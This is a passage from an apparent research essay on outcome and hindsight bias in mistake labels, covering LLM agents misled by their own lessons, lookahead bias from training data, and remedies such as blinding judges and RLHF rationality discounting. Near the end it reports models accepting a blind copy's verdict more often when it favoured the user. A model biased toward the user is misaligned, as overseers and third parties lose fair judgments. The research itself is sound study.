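| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

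The lesson and the reported failure had a large effect on the choice only together. Models that knew about the failure but read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson chose the worse tool only 0.4% of the time, and models that read the same lesson after a success chose it 0.2% of the time. The combination had a large effect even though the lesson added no evidence about the tools beyond what was in the log and the report.

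Some of these choices may have been reasonable, since a tool that failed a moment ago might still be broken. In half of the tasks, a statement in the log ruled this out by describing failures as independent, one-off events. Having the lesson increased the result's influence by 4.2 percentage points in those tasks and by 18.1 in the others. The 4.2 points are clear errors, while the 18.1 also include guesses that the tool might be faulty, though the lesson gave no new reason for such a guess.

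The models differed widely. After an unlucky failure of the better tool, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse one 39.1% of the time with the lesson and 4.3% with an irrelevant note. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 27.7% of the time with the lesson and never with the irrelevant note. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7, Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3 showed smaller but clear effects. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool in these conditions. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described a single failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

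Each model read its own lessons, so these figures cannot show whether the weaker models wrote worse lessons or interpreted them worse. Mentioning the worse tool does not seem to have caused the wrong choices. Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 67% of its lessons after such failures and still chose correctly, while Grok 4.7 named it in none and chose wrongly about one time in ten. In the examples Nakayashiki prints, a lesson recommends switching tools after an error within a run, and the model then applies this advice to the start of the next run.

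Lucky successes had almost no effect on the models' judgements. People in the experiments described earlier often rated decisions higher after a success, so the models' behaviour was more one-sided. The instructions may explain part of the difference. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to think about why the attempt failed and how to prevent another failure, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. Rewording the instructions reduced the effect, which fits this explanation. However, the scripted agent gave a reason only when it chose the better tool, so the good and bad decisions differed in more than the choice of tool.

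The same risk applies to human evaluators and model judges who work from a form. If a hospital asks reviewers of failed operations "what should the surgeon have done differently?", the question implies that the surgeon made a mistake. The experiment shows that a written verdict on one unlucky result can outweigh hundreds of recorded runs, at least for some current models. It does not show how often this happens outside invented tasks, and the models chose tools instead of judging a person.

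### Outcomes that a model has already learned

An experimenter can hide an outcome from a human evaluator by leaving it out of the description, as long as the evaluator has not heard of the case. This is harder with a language model, because its training data may describe the outcome. A model asked whether the Army Corps of Engineers should have held back the water at Keystone Dam in October 1986 may already associate the place and date with a flood.

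Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, found that knowledge of this kind affected models' predictions of companies' risks from their earnings calls and of election winners from candidates' biographies. *DatedGPT*, by Yan and Tang, cites an earlier study in which a model used earnings calls from 2019 to predict risks for 2020, and 6.8% of its answers mentioned "COVID-19", a term that did not exist when the calls took place. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, found that models often use later knowledge even when prompts set explicit cutoff dates.

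Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, offers a way to find out what brings this stored knowledge into an answer. The test uses 258 monthly summaries of the American economy, each containing only figures that had been published by then. A model reads one summary and predicts which way the market will move. Jia varies the information about the date:

- The full version gives the date and other details that help to identify the period.
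- The date-only version gives the date without those details.
- The masked version removes both.
- The wrong-date version attaches a date 66 months away to the real figures.

To measure hindsight, Jia compares 11 months from crises, such as the 2008 crash, with 36 calm months. A model that uses only the figures may be more pessimistic in the crisis months, because the figures were often worse. But if adding the date to the same figures widens this gap between crisis and calm months, the model must be using something it learned about the period.

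All six of the 2026 models that Jia tested showed this effect, as did four of the five from 2025. None of the three 2024 models in which Jia could measure the effect showed it. Size alone does not seem to explain the change, since one affected model uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time and one unaffected model has 70 billion. Jia could not determine whether newer training methods or more recent training text caused it.

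The wrong dates produced especially clear evidence because a model's pessimism should follow the false date if it relied on memories of the period, and the true date if it relied on the figures. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by the false dates than by the true ones. So a date can bring up a general picture of a crisis when the data come from another time, and this can distort a model's judgment even if it doesn't recall the exact result.

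Removing the date helps but may not be enough. In GPT-5.4-mini, the other identifying details had a larger effect (19.4 points) than the date (14.4 points). A case description without a date could still mention a product, an official or a recent event that points to the period. Jia warns that "masking removes the trigger, not the knowledge", so judgments of a masked version may still reflect some hindsight, and the measured effects are lower bounds.

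Outcomes a model learned in training can also make it look like an unbiased judge when it is biased. Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate a famous business decision and tells it the result in only half of the trials. If the model already connects the company's name with bankruptcy, it has the outcome in both halves of the trials. The two sets of ratings may then be nearly the same, although both are too low. This comparison works only if the outcome is new to the model, as it was in Nakayashiki's invented tasks.

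A model's training data is unlikely to include the outcome for an ordinary patient whose records have never been public, but it may cover wider events that followed the decision. A model trained on text about the COVID-19 pandemic could rate a clinic as reckless for letting its mask supply run low in December 2019, even if the prompt doesn't mention anything that happened in 2020. Outcomes learned in training are most likely to affect judgments of famous decisions, which are also the ones people have most often called mistakes.

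## Ways to reduce or correct the contamination

The most direct remedy is to hide the outcome from evaluators until they have reached a verdict, because an outcome they don't know can't sway them. Remedies applied after they learn the outcome have to undo its influence.

### Before the verdict

Brownback and Kuhn tested hiding the outcome in their dice game by making some principals choose the punishment before they saw the roll. This kept luck from distorting the punishments and also made them twice as responsive to the agent's effort as those of principals who saw the roll first. Someone else has to hide the outcome, though, because most principals looked at the roll when they could. Outsiders with no stake in the game were less curious, but 55% still looked when it was free and 22% paid to look.

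Hiding the outcome also discards any evidence it could give about what the chooser knew. The loss is small if the evaluator can see that information directly. Before operating, a surgeon could write down what the scans show, the estimated risk and what the patient hopes for. If the patient then died, the death would tell the evaluator little more about what the surgeon knew. The timing matters because choosers misremember their own forecasts once they know the result. However, a surgeon who expects a review may write the record to look careful.

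A reviewer could also give a verdict before learning the outcome, and afterwards change it only if they can name a fact that the outcome revealed. Comparing the two verdicts would show how far the outcome moved the reviewer's judgment. Kneer and Skoczeń tested something similar by asking people to estimate the chance of a flood before they read how the story ended. Making the estimate first reduced the effect of the outcome somewhat but did not remove it.

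Hiding the outcome fails if the evaluator can guess it from the existence of a review. If a hospital reviews only failed operations, its reviewers can tell that each operation they are sent failed. Including successful operations solves this problem and also corrects the selective record that reviews of failures produce. In the earlier example of 1,000 operations, half of them careless, 125 fail and 875 succeed. Suppose the hospital reviews all the failures and a random 125 of the successes. A perfect reviewer finds carelessness in 100 of the failures and about 57 of the successes. Each reviewed success represents seven successes, so the estimated number of careless operations is 100 + 7 × 57, or about 500, which matches the actual number.

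### During the verdict

Evaluators often already know the outcome, and the simplest remedy is to tell them to ignore it, but this does little. Fischhoff's students barely changed their estimates when he told them to disregard the outcome, and the judge's warning in Kamin and Rachlinski's mock trial made no difference to the verdicts. Timing may be part of the problem, because courts usually give such instructions after jurors have heard the evidence. When researchers warned mock jurors before presenting the evidence, the warning significantly reduced hindsight bias in both cases they tested.

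Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently gives them a task other than trying to forget the outcome. Kneer and Skoczeń found that imagining other outcomes helped somewhat, though the actual outcome still affected judgments of risk and blame. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, Hirt and Markman found that people benefit about equally from considering the opposite outcome and from considering any other outcome. The review finds only limited evidence that this improves clinical reasoning. In one study, medical students who used a format that prompted them to consider alternatives suggested a wider range of diagnoses and justified their decisions more fully, but it is unclear whether they diagnosed patients more accurately.

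The technique may also work for an unhelpful reason. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people may settle on a judgment between two explanations, or may become less certain and move to the middle of the scale. Either would lower an inflated estimate. But if a surgeon really did ignore an obvious danger, moving the evaluator towards the middle would make the verdict less accurate.

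Showing evaluators several cases side by side has produced conflicting results. When Kneer and Skoczeń's participants saw two farmers who had made the same choice, only one of whom was hit by a flood, most judged the two equally negligent. Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) expected a similar benefit in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, but participants who evaluated two people together gave more weight to outcomes than those who evaluated only one. One of the two people had fair intentions but a bad outcome, and the other had selfish intentions but a good outcome. The same thing happened when people recommended how to divide money between investment managers.

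The difference probably comes from what the evaluators had to compare. The two farmers differed only in their luck, so people who saw them together could easily tell that luck was the only reason to treat them differently. Sezer and colleagues' pairs also differed in their intentions, which are harder to compare than results. In their last experiment, drawing attention to intentions before revealing the outcomes helped people who saw both cases overcome the bias. Side-by-side comparison can work well when the relevant feature is easy to see. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias: Joint Versus Separate Evaluation* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2016) found that employers comparing candidates together focused more on individual performance and less on gender stereotypes.

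Francesca Gino, a co-author of *Overcoming the outcome bias*, has faced allegations of data fabrication in other papers. In Many Co-Authors, a project that documents where the data in Gino's joint papers came from, her three co-authors on this paper all say that she did not help collect the data for any of its five experiments. Zhang adds that Zhang and Sezer collected and analysed all of the data.

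These results suggest showing labellers pairs of cases in which two choosers had the same information and made the same choice but got different outcomes. Such pairs are easy to write but rare in real records. Putting ten assorted cases on one page instead may make the mistake labels worse.

Of the three remedies that Kneer and Skoczeń tried, having an expert state the risk worked best, but it removed only a quarter to a half of the outcome's effect on blame. It also requires someone who can work out the risk without being influenced by the outcome.

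### What courts do

Courts rarely review a decision that turned out well, and they can't hide that somebody was harmed. But they can limit what jurors hear and change the question jurors have to answer.

Brownback and Kuhn give the example of the collateral source rule, which most American states follow in some form. It keeps jurors from learning whether a victim has already received compensation for the loss. A court can also split a trial, so that the jury decides who was at fault before it hears how badly the victim was hurt. The experiment with anesthesiologists suggests this could matter, since they judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent. But a split trial hides only the size of the harm. The students in the drawbridge case would still have known the river had flooded, because the flood was the reason for the lawsuit.

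American corporate law goes further with the business judgment rule. Courts presume that a company's directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. If directors approve a merger and it fails, shareholders can't win by persuading a judge that the merger was unwise. They generally have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly careless in how they reached the decision. Engert and Goldluecke give an economic argument for this leniency. In their model, the threat of liability can discourage managers from taking worthwhile risks, so it is best to hold them liable only in egregious cases, where the evidence of carelessness is precise. Some lawyers have similarly proposed requiring stronger proof of fault in other negligence cases.

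A designer could apply the same idea to labels by counting a choice as a mistake only when the evaluator condemns it strongly. In the bypass case, under the earlier assumptions, 39% of evaluators rate a sound planner's choice below zero after he dies, and 79% do so for a reckless planner. If the threshold is −2 instead, those shares fall to about 6% and 31%, and the label multiplies the odds of recklessness by more than five instead of two. But the stricter threshold would miss most of the reckless men who die and nearly all of those who live, so it is useful only if the learner does not treat the absence of a label as approval. These figures are rough because they depend on the tails of an assumed bell curve.

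### Correcting ratings afterwards

If people have already rated the decisions knowing how they turned out, a statistical correction may still remove some of the bias. *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2020) develops one for ratings of university courses. Students who receive higher grades tend to rate a course more highly, so a university that averages the ratings rewards lenient marking. The university knows each student's grade, so it knows which students are likely to be more generous, but not by how much.

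The method treats each rating as a sum of three parts:

y = x + b + z.

Here y is the rating one person gives to one item, x is the item's true quality, b is the bias caused by the outcome that person saw, and z is random error. The user supplies an ordering of the biases. For decisions, this could be that no evaluator's bias after a failure is higher than any evaluator's bias after a success. The method then finds the values of x and b that respect this ordering and minimise

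sum of (y − x − b)² + λ × sum of b².

The first sum measures how much of the ratings remains unexplained, and the second penalises large biases. The number λ controls the balance between them. At λ = 0, the method attributes as much of the ratings to bias as it can. As λ grows without limit, the method stops using bias, and its estimate of each item's quality becomes the plain average of the item's ratings.

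Suppose two treatments, A and B, are equally sensible given their odds, and both deserve a rating of 1. Ten evaluators rate each treatment, each reading about a different patient. A works for eight of its ten patients and B for two. After a failure, half the evaluators ignore the result and the other half take off two points.

| Treatment | Ratings after successes | Ratings after failures | Plain average |
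|---|---|---|---|
| A | eight ratings of 1 | one of 1, one of −1 | 0.8 |
| B | two ratings of 1 | four of 1, four of −1 | 0.2 |

The plain averages make A look much better. Now take λ = 0, so that b = y − x. One evaluator gave A a 1 after a failure, which implies a bias of 1 − x(A). Two gave B a 1 after a success, which implies a bias of 1 − x(B). Under the ordering, the bias after a failure cannot be higher than the bias after a success, so x(A) must be at least as large as x(B). Comparing B's failures with A's successes in the same way shows that x(B) must be at least as large as x(A). The method therefore rates the treatments as equally good, and it doesn't require knowing how far failures lower the ratings.

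However, it puts both of them at 0.5, when the correct value is 1. The ratings don't show where an unbiased evaluator would have placed them, so the method assumes that the biases average out to zero. A university that wants to rank its courses can accept this, but it is a serious problem for a mistake label, which depends on whether the rating falls above or below a fixed point.

The example also works only because some evaluators ignored the failures. If every evaluator had taken off exactly one point after a failure, the plain averages would again have been 0.8 and 0.2. Those averages already fit the ordering, so the method would have left them unchanged. Comparing successes with successes and failures with failures would be enough in that case. Wang and colleagues prove that their method finds the true qualities in several settings without random error, but the proof assumes that biases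 follow a bell curve, with almost no gap between the highest bias after a failure and the lowest after a success.

Real ratings contain both bias and random error, so someone has to choose λ. Wang and colleagues let the data choose it:

1. Arrange the ratings in a random order that fits the known ordering of the biases.
2. Pair neighbouring ratings of the same item, and put one of each pair aside.
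3. For each candidate λ, estimate the qualities and biases from the remaining ratings.
4. Predict each rating that was put aside, using the estimated quality of its item and the biases of its nearest neighbours in the ordering. Repeat this for many possible orders and average the predicted biases.
5. Keep the λ that gives the smallest prediction error.

In simulations, this correction was more accurate than the plain average and the median when bias affected some items more than others. It did worse than the plain average when the ratings contained only random error, because it sometimes corrected a bias that wasn't there. With both bias and random error, it was noticeably less accurate than it would have been with the best possible λ. Wang and colleagues also used real grades from ten sessions of a business statistics course at Indiana University, where the correction improved as the grades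 became more detailed. They still simulated the students' ratings, so the tests do not show how well the method handles real people's biases.

The method requires a kind of decision that recurs with different results, such as the same operation offered to many similar patients. Students in one course receive different grades, but everyone who judges the 55-year-old man's operation knows that he died. If all of their ratings are low, a poor choice and a shared bias explain this equally well. The method also requires the right ordering, which Wang and colleagues tell users to validate separately. Assuming that success raises ratings is not always safe, because in some experiments people rated winners lower than losers. Wang and colleagues suggest using the correction alongside the plain average and gathering more information when the two disagree.

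Later evidence from academic conferences supports the concern behind the method but suggests a simpler solution there. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports that authors gave higher marks to reviews that recommended accepting their papers. Other reviewers and the people overseeing them showed no strong trend of this kind, so a conference could ask them to rate reviews instead. Relying on outsiders is less promising for judgments of risky decisions, since outsiders in the dice game were as biased by luck as the people who had lost money.

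A designer could supply the missing reference point by mixing in invented cases whose correct rating is known. For example, Baron and Hershey's choice between two equally good tests should be rated exactly 0. Randomly assigning outcomes to these cases would show how much the outcome shifts each evaluator's ratings and what those ratings would have been without it. The correction assumes that evaluators treat the invented cases like the real ones.

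### Discounting suspect preferences

Developers who train language models on human preferences face the same choice between correcting a verdict and giving it less weight. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P = logistic(β × (r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers, β is the person's assumed rationality, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With a high β, people nearly always pick the better answer. When β is zero they choose at random, and their choice says nothing about the rewards.

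Developers normally use one β for every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set it separately for each one. A language model acting as judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice, and then

β = logistic(k × (θ − D)).

The threshold θ determines how likely bias must be for a choice to be discounted, and k determines how sharply the discount sets in. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. The judge assesses the answer the person chose as well as the question, so someone who avoids a well-known trap keeps full weight, even though most people fall into it.

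Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on those preferences, and used it to train a small language model, Mistral-7B. The original model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Training with a fixed β lowered this rate to less than 2%, whereas training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%. The model's score on a separate truthfulness test hardly changed.

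The method's success depends heavily on how reliably the judge detects the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, the adjustment improved the trained model's accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 questions with known answers for each kind of bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong and reverse its scores. Jhang notes that the collection includes hindsight bias, but there is no separate figure for it in the overall results.

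Outcome bias in mistake labels would probably be harder for a judge to detect. Each test question had one answer that the researchers treated as correct, so choosing the other was itself a sign of bias. When a failed operation is labelled a mistake, the label alone does not show whether that verdict is right. A judge could treat every verdict that agrees with the outcome as suspect, but it would have to do this for approval after a success as well as blame after a failure. If it discounted only the blame, the learner would keep all the undeserved approval that reckless choosers receive when they get lucky.

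Discounting with a low β treats a suspect choice as uninformative. Unlike the correction for course ratings, it does not estimate what the person would have said without the bias. This is cautious, but it leaves little evidence if nearly all the evaluators are biased in the same direction.

### Blinding a model judge

When the judge is a language model, a developer can put the same question to a fresh copy that hasn't been given the outcome, which is impossible with a human evaluator. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this approach with information about race and gender. They gave two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They then removed race and gender from each case to see exactly how the same model would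 have answered without that information.

Telling the models to ignore this information reduced some of the differences between groups but moved the answers further from the blind ones. The table gives the average distance, in log-odds, between each model's answer and its own blind answer. A distance of zero would mean that the information had no effect.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
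|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

Showing a model a version of the case without the race and gender didn't help either when the full version was still in the conversation. It did help to give the model the answer from a blind copy of itself, one that had seen only the version without those details. Both models usually adopted that answer, which brought their answers closer to the blind ones than any instruction had.

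In another test, where the models judged a dispute between the user and someone else, they adopted the blind copy's answer more often when it favoured the user. A developer who wants a blind verdict should therefore record the copy's answer without letting the informed model revise it. The developer should also arrange the blinding, because the models consulted a copy in at most about a third of cases when Christian and Mazor left it up to them. The models also didn't always remove the information they were trying to hide. When told to ignore gender, GPT-4.1 still used a gendered pronoun in a third of the questions it sent to its copy.

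Christian and Mazor did not test outcomes, and both models they used are now old. The procedure should also work for outcomes if someone can delete every trace of the result from the file. That may be difficult when a complaint comes from "the patient's widow", since the phrase reveals that the patient died. Deletion also can't remove an outcome that the model learned in training.

The newer models in Jhang's hindsight test overcorrected slightly when told to set a result aside. Comparing a model's answers with those of a copy that hasn't been shown the result would reveal an error in either direction.

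Jhang found no consistent benefit from asking a model for several estimates instead of one, although averaging a person's repeated guesses can make them more accurate. With five weighted estimates, the hindsight shift increased in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and in Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher setting. In a related test, the models read that an event had happened and then estimated its probability, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates made gpt-oss-120b's average error 10.7 percentage points larger and Claude Sonnet 5.5's 4.2 points smaller. These changes show that the format alone can make a judgment more or less accurate, though the errors are not hindsight bias, because the models were supposed to use the result.

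One likely reason is that a model writes its five estimates in a single answer, so they are not independent. Asking for the estimates also changes the answer itself. In a later experiment by Jhang, asking models to weight their estimates increased three kinds of error by 2 to 4 points. Using those weights in the average, instead of counting the estimates equally, changed the errors by less than a tenth of a point. In a small pilot, GPT-4o-mini's average error on probability problems rose from 10.9 to 19.3 points with five free estimates, but fell to 7.3 when the model first had to commit to a single number.

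### Which standard to correct towards

All of these remedies assume that an outcome should not affect whether a choice counts as a mistake. Most participants in the study by Aiyer and colleagues thought that outcomes should count, although the students in the original experiments had mostly said the opposite. Designers use mistake labels to learn the normative assumptions that people share. If most people think that failure makes a choice worse, a designer who removes the influence of outcomes overrides the judgment that was supposed to justify using the labels.

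The law also takes outcomes into account. Brownback and Kuhn point out that in Oregon the minimum sentence was 25 years for murder but 10 for attempted aggravated murder. A legislature chose that difference deliberately, so it is hard to dismiss as an error of judgment.

Asking people which of their verdicts are unreliable doesn't correct the contamination. *Normative assumptions* considers training a system on a database of statements that people have labelled as lies or partial truths, and objects that this is "just asking humans again, at a meta level". If people's statements about their values can mislead, so can their statements about which of those statements to trust. Using one group to label another's statements only replaces the first group's biases with the second's. Members of a panel that marks which mistake labels are contaminated may likewise be biased by the outcome, or may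 think that outcomes ought to count.

One approach is to prefer the verdicts people endorse after reflection. Kneer and Skoczeń's participants mostly judged the two farmers equally negligent once they could compare them, which suggests that many people would withdraw their harsher verdict on the unlucky one. But only about half assigned them equal punishment, and Sezer and colleagues found that comparing cases can also increase the weight people give to outcomes. The designer must therefore decide which conditions count as good reflection, and that choice can determine the answer.

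Another reply is based on consistency. *Normative assumptions* suggests that people call behaviour irrational when it changes for reasons that should not matter, so rationality is largely a theory of which situations are equivalent. On this view, an evaluator who approves of a choice when the patient lives but condemns the same choice when the patient dies is being inconsistent. Someone who thinks outcomes count will answer that the two cases are not equivalent.

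In Armstrong's example of anchoring, if people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number, almost everyone calls it a bias. If they offer more because the seller complimented them, it looks more reasonable, and if the whole exchange will be broadcast, it looks perfectly rational. The behaviour changes in the same way each time, but we judge it differently depending on whether we think the cause is something people care about. Armstrong proposes that designers first identify the main emotions and stories through which people understand themselves, train a system to recognise these, and only then let it interpret people's answers. As Armstrong acknowledges, this still relies on human answers, but to questions that people may answer more reliably.

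The remaining reply is to adopt an explicit ex ante rule, under which a choice is a mistake only if it was a poor one given what the chooser knew and wanted at the time. Brian Tomasik's essay on intentions and outcomes, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, recommends judging choices this way when people already know a lot about the options. The rule does not imply that the majority is wrong about blame or punishment, and a designer can record those judgments separately. A value learner uses the "mistake" label to work out how a person turns aims into actions, and nobody can act on a result that has not happened yet. If the same operation is judged wise for one man and foolish for another, when neither could have known how his would turn out, the judgment gives them no way to choose better.

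The rule can also accommodate people who care about how they will feel after a failure. A man who knows he would bitterly regret losing a gamble has a reason to refuse it before he knows the outcome. Avoiding that regret counts among his aims whether he wins or loses.

If the designers adopt the rule, they, rather than the evaluators, decide that outcomes are irrelevant, so they cannot defend that part of the label by citing what most people think. They still depend on evaluators to judge what the chooser knew and whether the choice served the chooser's aims. Evaluators who reject the rule may apply it badly or ignore it, and even those who accept it may be unable to set the outcome aside.
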